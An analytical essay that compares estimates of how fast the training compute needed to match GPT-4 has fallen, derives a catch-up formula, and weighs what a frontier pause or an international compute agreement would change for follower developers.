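The largest dataset comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. It covers 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, almost all of them open-weight, and leaves out reasoning models. The performance measure is MMLU-Pro, adjusted so that random guessing scores zero. The researchers wanted to separate progress that everyone shares from the advantages of particular developers, so they fitted

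ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder.

The period term is 0.692 higher for models from July 2024 to March 2025 than for models from October 2022 to September 2023. Getting the same gain from compute alone would take 10^(0.692/0.789) ≈ 7.5 times as much compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the shared gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by roughly 3.4 each year.

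In the regression, all of the shared gain had appeared by the middle period, October 2023 to June 2024, when the period term was already 0.702. Among the 122 models from major developers, the shared gain shrinks to a factor of 2.2 and is not statistically distinguishable from no gain. The figure of 7.5 is therefore less reliable than the size of the dataset suggests.

Compute efficiency varies much more between developers than from one period to the next. By this measure, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as the typical small developer, and Microsoft got 60 times as much. Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on text written by stronger models, and the regression doesn't count the compute that went into producing that text. Even within one company, after adjusting for date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as models at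 the 10th percentile.

Mertens and colleagues also tracked the least training compute any model used to reach an adjusted score of 15%. Google's Flan-UL2 reached it in January 2023 with about 1.3e23 FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later needed only 2.5e21 FLOP, a 50-fold fall. With small developers included, the fall was close to 8,000-fold. Even if these falls took the full 26 months from January 2023 to the end of the data, the compute requirement fell by factors of about 6 and 60 a year.

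Neither figure is much evidence about GPT-4, because a score of 15% is far below its level. Even Llama 2 70B, which trailed GPT-4 by 17 points on ordinary MMLU, had an adjusted score of 30.2% on MMLU-Pro. The 50-fold fall also leaves out the compute used to train a larger model. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by removing parameters from that model and retraining what was left on the larger model's output. The 2.5e21 FLOP counted for Minitron 4B is enough to train a model of that size on only about 100 billion tokens. The 8,000-fold figure deserves even less weight, because the paper mentions it in passing and doesn't identify the model behind it.

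### The case for slower progress

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, argues that the learning algorithm itself has improved much less than the usual estimates imply. It attributes a large improvement to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced older networks in 2017 and 2018. For the period since then, it estimates gains of up to 3x from mixtures of experts, less than 1.5x from five smaller changes that other researchers had tested, and perhaps 2x from everything else. Together, these multiply to less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year.

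The essay does not deny that matching an old model has become much cheaper. Its main example is nanochat, a small open project that reproduces GPT-2's performance for $73, when OpenAI's original training run of 2019 cost about $43,000. The essay guesses how that 600-fold saving might break down:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (better use of the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600

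Only the factors of 5 and 8 reduce the number of operations. If that guess is right, the compute needed to match GPT-2's performance fell 40-fold in seven years, or by an average factor of 1.7 per year.

The essay also questions Amodei's 2025 estimate that improvements were worth a factor of about 4 per year, because it may involve double counting. A company that buys more chips may at first use them less efficiently, and its engineers then have to recover the lost speed. Counting that recovery as progress on top of the extra chips counts the same gain twice. This objection does not affect estimates in FLOP, which do not depend on how fast the chips run.

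Among the readers who offered data against the essay, one listed 15 techniques from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that the earlier tests had not covered. The reader estimated that one of them, a new way of adjusting parameters called Muon, gave a gain of about a factor of 2. One of the researchers behind those tests replied that they had deliberately covered only innovations up to 2023. The revised essay raised its estimate for the learning algorithm from a factor of 3–5 to a factor of 10.

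The same reader pointed out that Gopher, DeepMind's 2021 model, matched the HellaSwag scores of two later model families with about a tenth of the compute and no distillation. This shows how widely developers differ, but it is poor evidence of progress over time because the more efficient model is older. The essay's author replied that Gopher's training data had 20 times as much text from books, which could explain the gap.

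The essay's argument matters less for GPT-4 than it seems to, because the compute requirement reflects savings from data, distillation and post-training as well as from the learning algorithm. The essay gives no figures for most of these savings, and its argument is compatible with a requirement that falls severalfold each year. The argument is still a good reason not to read Scher's figures as a measure of how fast researchers invent better algorithms.

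Anson Ho reached a similar view in Epoch AI's newsletter that month, crediting the gains mostly to better data and partly to a few innovations that save more compute at larger scales. Even so, counting all training compute, Ho's best guess is that the compute requirement falls by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. Ho adds that this guess might change from one day to the next.

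### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Prediction of text, pre-training only, to 2023 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Fitted model, mostly pre-training | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Average gain shared by all developers | 3.4 | – |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, fitted equation | Most capable models, without distilled ones | 6 | 1 to 50 |
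| Scher, scores of 20 and above | Lowest compute, starting from GPT-4 | 8.6 | 8 to 33 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, direct method | Lowest compute in each band, median | 10 | 2 to 400 |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | Personal judgement, all training compute | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, median of all scores | Lowest compute at each score | 16 | 2 to 30,000 |
| Scher, 2025 | Personal judgement, catch-up | 20 | 2 to 200 |
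| Scher, weighted mean | Lowest compute at each score | 57 | – |

Post-training probably explains much of the gap between 3 and 8.6 times a year. Epoch AI estimated that reasoning improved results on GPQA and MATH about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. At 8.6 times a year, the requirement falls about 150-fold in the 28 months between GPT-4 and EXAONE. If reasoning accounted for a factor of 10, the remaining 15-fold fall equals 3.2 times a year, close to the estimates for pre-training. The agreement may be partly luck, since the gain from reasoning varies a lot by test. But if most of the difference came from a one-off change, the faster rate may not last.

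The starting model affects a line's slope most when the line covers a short period. All of Scher's lines for scores of 25 and above cover less than 14 months, so an inefficient first model can make them very steep. The line from GPT-4 covers 28 months, so a twofold error in its first compute figure changes the slope much less.

Distillation also makes the estimates differ, although it barely affects Ho and colleagues' main calculation, which follows the most capable models. Many of the lowest-compute models at GPT-4's level were distilled from stronger models, so excluding them would remove much of the recent fall in the compute requirement.

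The regression by Mertens and colleagues shows how much the typical developer gained, but the most efficient model sets the compute requirement. With a 41-fold spread in efficiency inside single companies, the most efficient model can improve much faster than the typical one. A line through the lowest-compute models therefore measures the requirement, although it also favours models that are unusually well tuned to the benchmarks.

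### The rate for GPT-4

Scher's trend line for models scoring 20 and above is best suited to measuring how fast the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell. It starts with GPT-4, tracks the lowest training compute among models that score this high, and counts savings from every source. The requirement falls by a factor of 8.6 a year, halving about every four months. The line's weakness is that it relies on an index on which EXAONE can outscore GPT-4 despite having far less knowledge.

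For a developer who also needs GPT-4's general knowledge, the better estimate is the fall of 5.3 times a year from GPT-4 to Qwen3-30B-A3B. At that rate, the compute requirement halves about every five months. This estimate uses fewer models, and Qwen3-30B-A3B only probably matches GPT-4, but gpt-oss-20b, which scores one point below GPT-4 on MMLU, gives a similar rate of 6.1 times a year. The factors of 16 and 57 mostly describe higher scores that models first reached in 2024 and 2025.

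## How well the trend would have predicted catch-up with GPT-4

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute requirement falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer limited to 1e24 FLOP would match GPT-4 in December 2025. Phi-4, trained within that limit, matched GPT-4 on several measures a year earlier, and Qwen3-30B-A3B probably matched it on general knowledge in April 2025. Rates of 20 and 60 times a year give dates that are too early, between December 2023 and March 2024. Scher's rate of 8.6 times a year gives a closer date, but Scher fitted it to models from the same period.

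### The catch-up formula

Suppose a leading developer trains a model with F operations, and a follower can afford at most c operations for a training run. If the compute requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is

F / r^t.

The follower can match the leader's model once this has fallen to c, which happens when r^t = F / c. Taking logarithms gives the wait in years:

t = ln(F / c) / ln(r)

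GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1e25 FLOP, 21 times as much as a follower limited to 1e24 FLOP can use. If the compute needed to match it falls by a factor of three each year (r = 3), the follower would have to wait ln(21) / ln(3) = 3.04 / 1.10 ≈ 2.8 years.

The predicted wait depends less on F than on r. If GPT-4 took twice the estimated compute, the wait grows by ln(2) / ln(r) years, which is about eight months at r = 3 and two months at r = 60. Squaring r, say from 3 to 9, halves the wait.

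The formula assumes that F was the requirement when the leader's model came out. If the leader used more compute than the best methods of the day needed, followers can catch up sooner than the formula predicts.

It also assumes that r is the same every year and at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a projection in which some improvements only help in large training runs. In that projection, efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 for developers whose compute grew with the frontier, but only every 13 months for a hypothetical developer who stayed at 1e18 FLOP. The difference should be smaller at the 1e24 limit, which is a million times higher, but the projection suggests that a follower with fixed compute may gain less than the average rate implies.

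The follower must also know the best methods and start at once. Epoch AI points out that even a developer that instantly understood a rival's new model would need perhaps three months to train its own. Working out the methods takes longer. A small academic team needed about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.

Finally, c covers only one training run. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with far less compute than the American leaders, spend much more of it on experiments than on final runs. A follower that has 1e24 FLOP in total and uses two thirds of it for experiments waits another ln(3) / ln(r) years, or one year if r = 3.

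### Matching GPT-4 with less than 1e24 FLOP

The table shows what the formula predicts for three compute limits, counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023.

| Yearly factor r | Limit of 1e25 FLOP | Limit of 1e24 FLOP | Limit of 1e23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 months (November 2023) | 33 months (December 2025) | 58 months (January 2028) |
| 5.3 | 5 months (August 2023) | 22 months (January 2025) | 38 months (May 2026) |
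| 8.6 | 4 months (July 2023) | 17 months (August 2024) | 30 months (September 2025) |
| 20 | 3 months (June 2023) | 12 months (March 2024) | 21 months (December 2024) |
| 60 | 2 months (May 2023) | 9 months (December 2023) | 16 months (July 2024) |

The next table shows when models trained with less than 1e24 FLOP reached GPT-4's scores. The last column gives the value of r that would have made the formula exactly right.

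| Measure | Original GPT-4 | Model that matched it | Its score | Release | Wait | r that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 67.0% | Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | July 2024 | 16 months | 9.8 |
| MATH | 52.9% | Qwen2.5-Turbo | 81.1% | November 2024 | 20 months | 6.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 35.7% or 39% | Phi-4 | 56.1% | December 2024 | 21 months | 5.7 |
| ECI | 126.0 | Phi-4 | 131.2 | December 2024 | 21 months | 5.7 |
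| MMLU | 86.4% | Qwen3-30B-A3B, probably | 89.5 (MMLU-Redux) | April 2025 | 25 months | 4.3 |

Someone had matched GPT-4 by these dates at the latest. Models built only for programming or mathematics may have reached GPT-4's score in their own subject earlier.

Some of the dates also depend on the exact compute limit. Epoch AI now puts Llama 3.1 8B at 1.2e24 FLOP, up from the 7.2e23 that the 6ND rule gives. On that estimate the model is over the limit, and the HumanEval date moves to November 2024, when Qwen2.5-Turbo scored 86.6%. A slightly higher limit could make the GPQA date earlier. In Epoch AI's tests, a DeepSeek chat model trained with 1.02e24 FLOP scored 42%, a little above GPT-4. The compute figure matches DeepSeek-V2, which came out in May 2024.

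The choice of GPT-4 version matters about as much. On the ECI, the June 2023 version scores 121.8, four points below the original. DeepSeek-V2 scores 124.4, so it beat the June version seven months before Phi-4 beat the original.

Even so, the actual waits of 16 to 25 months fit values of r between about 4 and 10 and rule out the extremes. At r = 3 the predicted wait is 8 to 17 months too long, and at r = 20 or 60 it is too short on every measure.

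Only the threefold rate fairly tests forecasting, because a forecaster could in principle have calculated it from the data available in 2023. The rates of 5.3 and 8.6 come from the models that later matched GPT-4, so they were bound to fit reasonably well. Scher's rates of 20 and 60 were not available until December 2025.

A careful forecaster would have used Ho and colleagues' whole range. Their 95% interval of 1.8 to 5.3 gives a wait of between 22 months and just over five years. The MMLU date falls inside that range, and the others fall just outside it. The conference paper's wider interval, 1.5 to 64, gives a wait of between nine months and seven and a half years. That range contains every date in the table but would have been too wide to help much with planning.

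### Limits of 1e25 and 1e23 FLOP

A follower limited to 1e25 FLOP could use almost half of GPT-4's compute, and the formula predicts a match by November 2023 even at the slowest rate. The first Llama 3 70B beat GPT-4 on HumanEval in April 2024, and Llama 3.1 70B beat it on MATH and GPQA in July. Qwen2-72B matched GPT-4 to within a third of a point on the ECI in June, and Qwen2.5-72B matched it on MMLU in September. All of these results came at least five months later than the formula predicts.

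The likely reason is that the formula leaves out the time a follower needs to work out the methods, collect data and train a model. When the predicted wait is only two to eight months, these delays can easily double it.

Whether a model trained with about 1e23 FLOP has matched GPT-4 depends on the test. EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, trained with 8.6e22 FLOP and released in July 2025, 28 months after GPT-4, beat it on GPQA and on the late-2025 Artificial Analysis index. The 8.6-fold rate predicts a match after 30 months, but Scher's line ends with EXAONE, so the agreement doesn't independently confirm the rate. The threefold rate predicts a match in January 2028. EXAONE did not match GPT-4's general knowledge, so developers who also needed that still had to wait.

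On GPQA, models matched GPT-4 within the three compute limits in July 2024, December 2024 and July 2025. Meeting the first limit took 16 months, although this required only a 2.1-fold saving in compute. The compute needed then fell another hundredfold in the next 12 months. No single value of r fits both periods. The early delay explains part of the difference, and reasoning training explains part of the later speed.

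### Scher's forecast for September 2026

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher made a forecast from a personal estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given score falls 20-fold each year. The forecast started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was released on 29 September 2025 and scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index with an estimated 3.8e24 FLOP of training compute. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 the lowest-compute model scoring 65 would have used about 1.9e23 FLOP, one-twentieth as much, with an 80% interval of 1.9e22 to 1.9e24.

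In response, Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, forecast 3e23, a 12.7-fold fall, with an interval of 6e22 to 1e24. Scher considered the two predictions quite similar. Shah added that the index would tend to overstate real catch-up progress.

The date has passed, but nobody appears to have published a result. The main obstacle is that the index has changed versions. By June 2026 it had reached version 4.1 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*), and on September's version even the leading model scored below 65. A fair check would run the late-2025 tests on the small models of 2026. It would also need those models' training compute, which developers often do not disclose.

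ECI scores provide a rough check on the forecasts. In February 2026 Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Epoch AI lists as a hosted model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. It scores 144.9, compared with 145.2 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Epoch gives no compute figure for it, but the 6ND rule can convert each compute forecast into the number of training tokens it implies.

| Training compute | Tokens needed with 3 billion active parameters |
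|---|---|
| 1.9e23 FLOP (Scher's central forecast) | 11 trillion |
| 3e23 FLOP (Shah's central forecast) | 17 trillion |
| 6.5e23 FLOP (if Alibaba used as much text as for Qwen3) | 36 trillion |
| 1e24 FLOP (top of Shah's interval) | 56 trillion |
| 1.9e24 FLOP (top of Scher's interval) | 106 trillion |

Alibaba is unlikely to have trained the model on three times as much text as Qwen3, so its training compute almost certainly falls within Scher's interval and probably within Shah's. The model probably took more compute than either central forecast, but it came out seven months before the deadline. If it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the compute required fell about sixfold in five months, which is faster than Scher's rate.

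This is weaker than a proper resolution. The 90% intervals for both ECI scores are about 10 points wide, and two models with the same ECI score may score differently on the Artificial Analysis index. Scher's interval is also easy to satisfy because it includes any yearly factor from 2 to 200, even the threefold rate that Scher was arguing against.

### Why open models are only months behind

Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. This is consistent with waits of one to three years because the two figures measure different things.

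For each day in that period, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score and looked for the most recent date on which the best model available was not significantly better. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. The test is lenient because the open model only had to come out ahead in 5% of those samples. Requiring a higher score outright lengthens the lag to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress, which is closer to the six-month lag from the stricter test.

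Other comparisons give similar or longer lags:

- For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average of three months and about 7 points.
- Epoch AI puts Chinese models an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.
- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists lags of 6 to 7 months on cyber tasks and about 7 months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.
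- On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

Public benchmarks probably make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from some outside services running the open models badly during testing. Epoch also notes that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models.

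The lag is measured against closed models that keep improving, so a developer who stays four months behind matches each one only after rivals have surpassed it. Open models can also take much longer than the average lag to match a particular model. On the ECI, they matched GPT-4 only around June 2024, 15 months after its release.

Most importantly, the followers in these comparisons don't have a fixed compute limit. DeepSeek used 3.3e24 FLOP for V3 in December 2024 and, by Epoch's estimate, 9.7e24 for V4-Pro 16 months later, an increase of about 2.2 times a year. If a follower's compute grows by a factor of g each year, the wait becomes

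t = ln(F / c) / (ln(r) + ln(g)).

At r = 3, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would take 25 months to match the leader's model if its compute stayed fixed, and 15 months if its compute grew by 2.2 times a year. At r = 8.6, it would take 13 and 9 months. Because growing compute shortens the wait, the lag between open and closed models can't show how long a developer with fixed compute would wait.

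### Forecasting from a more recent gap

Epoch estimates that xAI used 5e26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, which is 500 times a limit of 1e24. It estimates 6.6e25 FLOP for GPT-5, which scored slightly higher a month later. Both estimates are speculative.

| Yearly factor r | Wait from 5e26 to 1e24 FLOP | Wait from 6.6e25 to 1e24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7 years | 3.8 years |
| 10 | 2.7 years | 1.8 years |
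| 20 | 2.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 60 | 1.5 years | 1.0 years |

The second column of waits is the better guide, even though GPT-5 is the stronger model. Grok 4 evidently used far more compute than its level required, which breaks the formula's assumption about F. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 confirmed this in January 2026, when it scored 148.2 on the ECI, level with Grok 4's 147.4, with an estimated 5.8e24 FLOP. Starting from 5e26 FLOP, the formula gives a wait of four years at r = 3 and 13 months at r = 60, but the actual wait was under seven months.

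The closed frontier models of 2026 have no public compute estimates. Epoch's table leaves the figure blank for models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A forecaster today would therefore have to guess F as well as r, and r could change if the leading developers paused. Guessing F ten times too high adds about two years to the predicted wait at r = 3, and about seven months at r = 60.

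## What a frontier pause would change

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that slowing AI development could greatly reduce its risks if it gained "even an extra year or two" for safety work. But Amodei also thinks American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a reposted news commentary. If the American laboratories stopped training better models and everyone else continued at the same pace, followers would reach the paused level within about a year. The leaders would lose their lead and gain less time than Amodei wants.

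The GPT-4 record doesn't show whether followers would keep up that pace during a pause, because while they were catching up, OpenAI and its rivals kept releasing stronger models for them to learn from. A pause would stop those releases, but it would also stop the leaders' progress.

### Delays, pauses and bans

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. The statement describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. President Trump has opposed slowing down for the same reason. Kumari (2026) quotes him in *AI slow down* as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

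Amodei's proposal is milder than a pause. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Anthropic instead put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, and it now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Delays this short barely affect catch-up, because at the rates measured for GPT-4, the compute needed to match a model falls by about a fifth in six weeks.

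*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a much stricter regime. Governments would ban training runs above a compute threshold, move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and keep track of new chips. They would also restrict research that makes the threshold less effective, such as work on general capabilities or on training across scattered clusters. Countries would check one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models, provided none was catastrophically dangerous. Barnett focuses on training because it is easier to control than running a model. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

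The regime builds on a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the draft, monitoring starts at 1e22 FLOP, which 16 H100 chips can perform in about a week. Even EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, trained with 8.6e22 FLOP, would have needed monitoring. Nobody may further train a model that existed before the agreement with more than 1e23 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar "Compute Pause Button", which would work through chip supplies and licences or controls on the hardware.

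| | Short delays, as at Anthropic | Voluntary pause by the leaders | Agreement on compute and research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' training | Resumes after weeks or months | Stops | Stops above the threshold |
| Followers' compute | Keeps growing | Keeps growing | Capped |
| Followers' research | Continues | Continues | Restricted |
| Existing models | Available | Available unless leaders withdraw them | Available, with limits on further training |

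In the catch-up formula, a voluntary pause fixes only the leader's compute, F. An agreement also caps the follower's compute, c, and is meant to reduce the yearly factor, r.

Without limits on research, a compute threshold becomes less effective over time. Suppose a dangerous model takes 1e25 FLOP to train when the agreement begins. If the requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year (r = 3), it reaches the unmonitored level of 1e22 after 6.3 years. At r = 8.6 it takes 3.2 years, and at r = 60 it takes 1.7. Barnett therefore thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold back progress for more than a few months. Few people can advance the frontier, so if governments interviewed researchers regularly, a secret programme might struggle to recruit them unnoticed. But states that refuse to open military data centres to inspectors may also refuse to open classified research.

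### Weaker teachers and less to copy

Many of the models that matched GPT-4, including Phi-4 and Qwen3-30B-A3B, had learned from models well above GPT-4's level. If the frontier paused, a model trained to match the best existing one would have no stronger model to learn from.

Followers could train on the paused model's outputs, but student models usually end up somewhat weaker than their teachers, as R1's students did and Phi-4 did on most tests. The record of matching GPT-4 therefore probably overstates how fast followers would reach the top of a paused frontier. It is a better guide to how fast they would reach lower capability levels, where stronger teachers would still be available.

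Leading companies could also restrict access to their models. Chhabra (2025) testified to the US Senate that in September 2025 Anthropic had barred customers in countries such as China, along with companies anywhere that were majority-owned from those countries. Epoch AI notes that companies could keep their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers. However, such restrictions can be evaded. The Decoder reports Anthropic's claim that Chinese laboratories used thousands of fake accounts to collect its models' output.

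Anthropic says that stopping both this copying and the evasion of chip export controls might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Epoch AI had put the average lag of Chinese models at seven months, so a lead that long would be roughly two to three times the earlier gap. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict. Its estimate also covers both measures together, so it doesn't show how much stopping the copying alone would achieve.

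Followers also learn methods from leaders, through papers, gossip and researchers who change jobs. Epoch AI says that companies with a lot of compute, mainly OpenAI and Google, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. If they published less during a pause, followers would have to find more of the next improvements themselves. *America First*, an essay on pacing, suggests that slowing American laboratories would probably slow progress on open models elsewhere, though it calls this speculation. It also notes that leaders could keep improving their models internally while releasing less, in which case their lead would grow without outsiders seeing it.

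Finding improvements also takes compute for experiments, and followers have much less compute than leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Chinese developers can't easily make up the difference with domestic chips. According to an analysis that Anthropic cites, the total computing capacity of Huawei's chips would be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. A voluntary pause might ease the shortage slightly if leaders rented out chips they no longer needed for training.

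### Methods that pay off only at large scale

Some algorithmic improvements save a larger fraction of the compute in bigger training runs. Ho and colleagues estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that such improvements account for most of that gain.

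They began with a small modern Transformer. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Most changes were worth less than a factor of 2. The researchers also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that Transformers replaced. All the changes together were worth a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Adding published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens gives

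7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76,

which is still about 290 times too small.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. A Transformer with 2017-style components did not fall further behind the modern one as the target error dropped, so the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM came from its basic design.

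The researchers extended these curves to 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for 2023 training budgets:

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of parameters and text) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400.

The exact total is 3,360, and the first two factors account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For a training run of only 1e16 FLOP, the gain over the same period might have been about 20-fold.

These numbers come from experiments on very small models, the largest being a Transformer with 29 million parameters and an LSTM with 20.5 million. Epoch AI objects that the extrapolation covers about five powers of ten, and that the dependence on scale might change over that range. The factor of 352 is sensitive to the slope of the LSTM curve, and Gundlach and colleagues concede that better-tuned LSTMs might scale better. They ran no experiments on training data and left out reasoning training and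 everything else invented after 2023. Epoch AI adds that models improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

The study casts more doubt on forecasts based on progress since 2012 than on the record of how much compute it takes to match GPT-4. GPT-4 and Qwen3-30B-A3B are both Transformers, and Qwen3-30B-A3B used about a thirtieth of the compute. An advantage that grows with scale cannot explain that reduction, because developers achieved it with smaller training runs.

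Large training runs could still matter for discovering methods. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a valuable method may look unimpressive or even harmful in a small experiment. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended too little training text for large models, partly because they had extrapolated from small ones. DeepMind corrected this partly by training Chinchilla, which took about 5.9e23 FLOP by the 6ND rule, more than a laboratory limited to 1e23 FLOP could have used.

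### Much of the research needs little compute

The Transformer took little compute to discover. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the experiments in the paper that introduced it used 4e19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. That is 1/250 of the level at which monitoring would start under the draft agreement. The method behind most of the gain in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction therefore attracted attention without a large run.

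Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each one, he added up the compute of the experiments in the original paper and noted how much hardware the researchers had. Capping experiments at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have allowed about half of the innovations, as would capping hardware at eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically.

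The half of the innovations that survives may help less with catch-up. Nine of the 36 needed almost no operations to test, and many such methods only make the same calculation run faster, which doesn't lower the compute required.

The counts also omit failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. Barnett covered only open models and left out post-training, which contributed much of the recent saving in compute. But researchers under a cap would presumably waste less compute than these did.

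A cap may have more effect in future. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the median requirement grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. If the trend continues, it will reach around 1e24 FLOP in 2028, on hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels might slow research, although they would still be a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used for frontier models in 2025.

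### What followers would still have

A pause would not remove existing open-weight teacher models, and the draft agreement acknowledges that governments can't stop people using them. The agreement's limit of 1e23 FLOP on further training would also allow plenty of distillation. Training Qwen2.5-14B on R1's answers took 3.4e20 FLOP, about 1/300 of the limit.

Generating training text counts as using a model, not training one. R1 could generate a trillion tokens with about 7.4e22 FLOP. Limits on training runs alone would not cover this, so an agreement would have to address it through the research restrictions.

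Followers would also know what is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, where one runner's success convinced others they could do it too. OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at 4e24 FLOP. Its speculative estimate for o1 is 4e25 FLOP, which assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and added relatively little compute.

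A tenfold saving in four months would mean r = 1,000, which nobody could sustain. DeepSeek had already trained V3 and needed only a final stage that took little compute to add reasoning, so the example is weak evidence for a steady yearly rate. It suggests that a follower with a good base model can catch up within months when the leader's advantage is mainly one idea. R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks, but that doesn't show it equalled o1 in general. In a pause, knowing what is possible would help followers reach the paused level but not pass it.

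AI systems now also do part of the research. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on progress at Anthropic. Its main result, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR estimates that about 80% of the acceleration could come from using AI in research and development, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, but progress need not have sped up by the same factor.

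If AI doubled the speed at which followers' methods improved, r would rise from 3 to 9 and the wait would halve. METR's result doesn't show that this would happen, because it concerns a leading company with plenty of chips and early access to its own models, and it measures capabilities, which depend on training compute as well as methods. Epoch AI expects leaders to gain more than followers from automated research because they can run more copies of better models. During a pause, though, followers could use the best models still on sale, and leaders would have no newer ones. Barnett's 2026 paper also warns that restrictions on human researchers would lose much of their effect once AI could do the research.

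### A tenfold gap when the target stands still

In April 2026 Epoch AI argued that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up for it through efficiency. A method helps them compete only if it benefits them more than the leaders. They have three ways to try:

- **Inventing better methods.** A shortage of compute encourages economical ideas, but leaders can run more experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for purchasing power.
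- **Copying the leaders.** Leaders copy in return, especially from open models, and hire researchers from smaller rivals.
- **Training on the leaders' models.** This does favour followers, but Epoch AI thinks it narrows the gap only severalfold.

Epoch AI does not rule out a breakthrough that changes this. Qwen3-30B-A3B probably matched GPT-4 with 1/32 of the compute, but GPT-4's scores were a fixed target. The followers in Epoch AI's analysis are trying to catch a leader that keeps improving, so the Qwen result does not contradict Epoch AI's conclusion.

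Suppose everyone's methods improve threefold a year. A tenfold gap stays tenfold in a race because the leader uses the new methods too. During a pause, only the follower benefits, and the catch-up formula gives 25 months to close the gap on a fixed budget. If distillation also cuts the compute requirement fourfold at the start, the remaining gap is 2.5-fold and takes 10 months to close.

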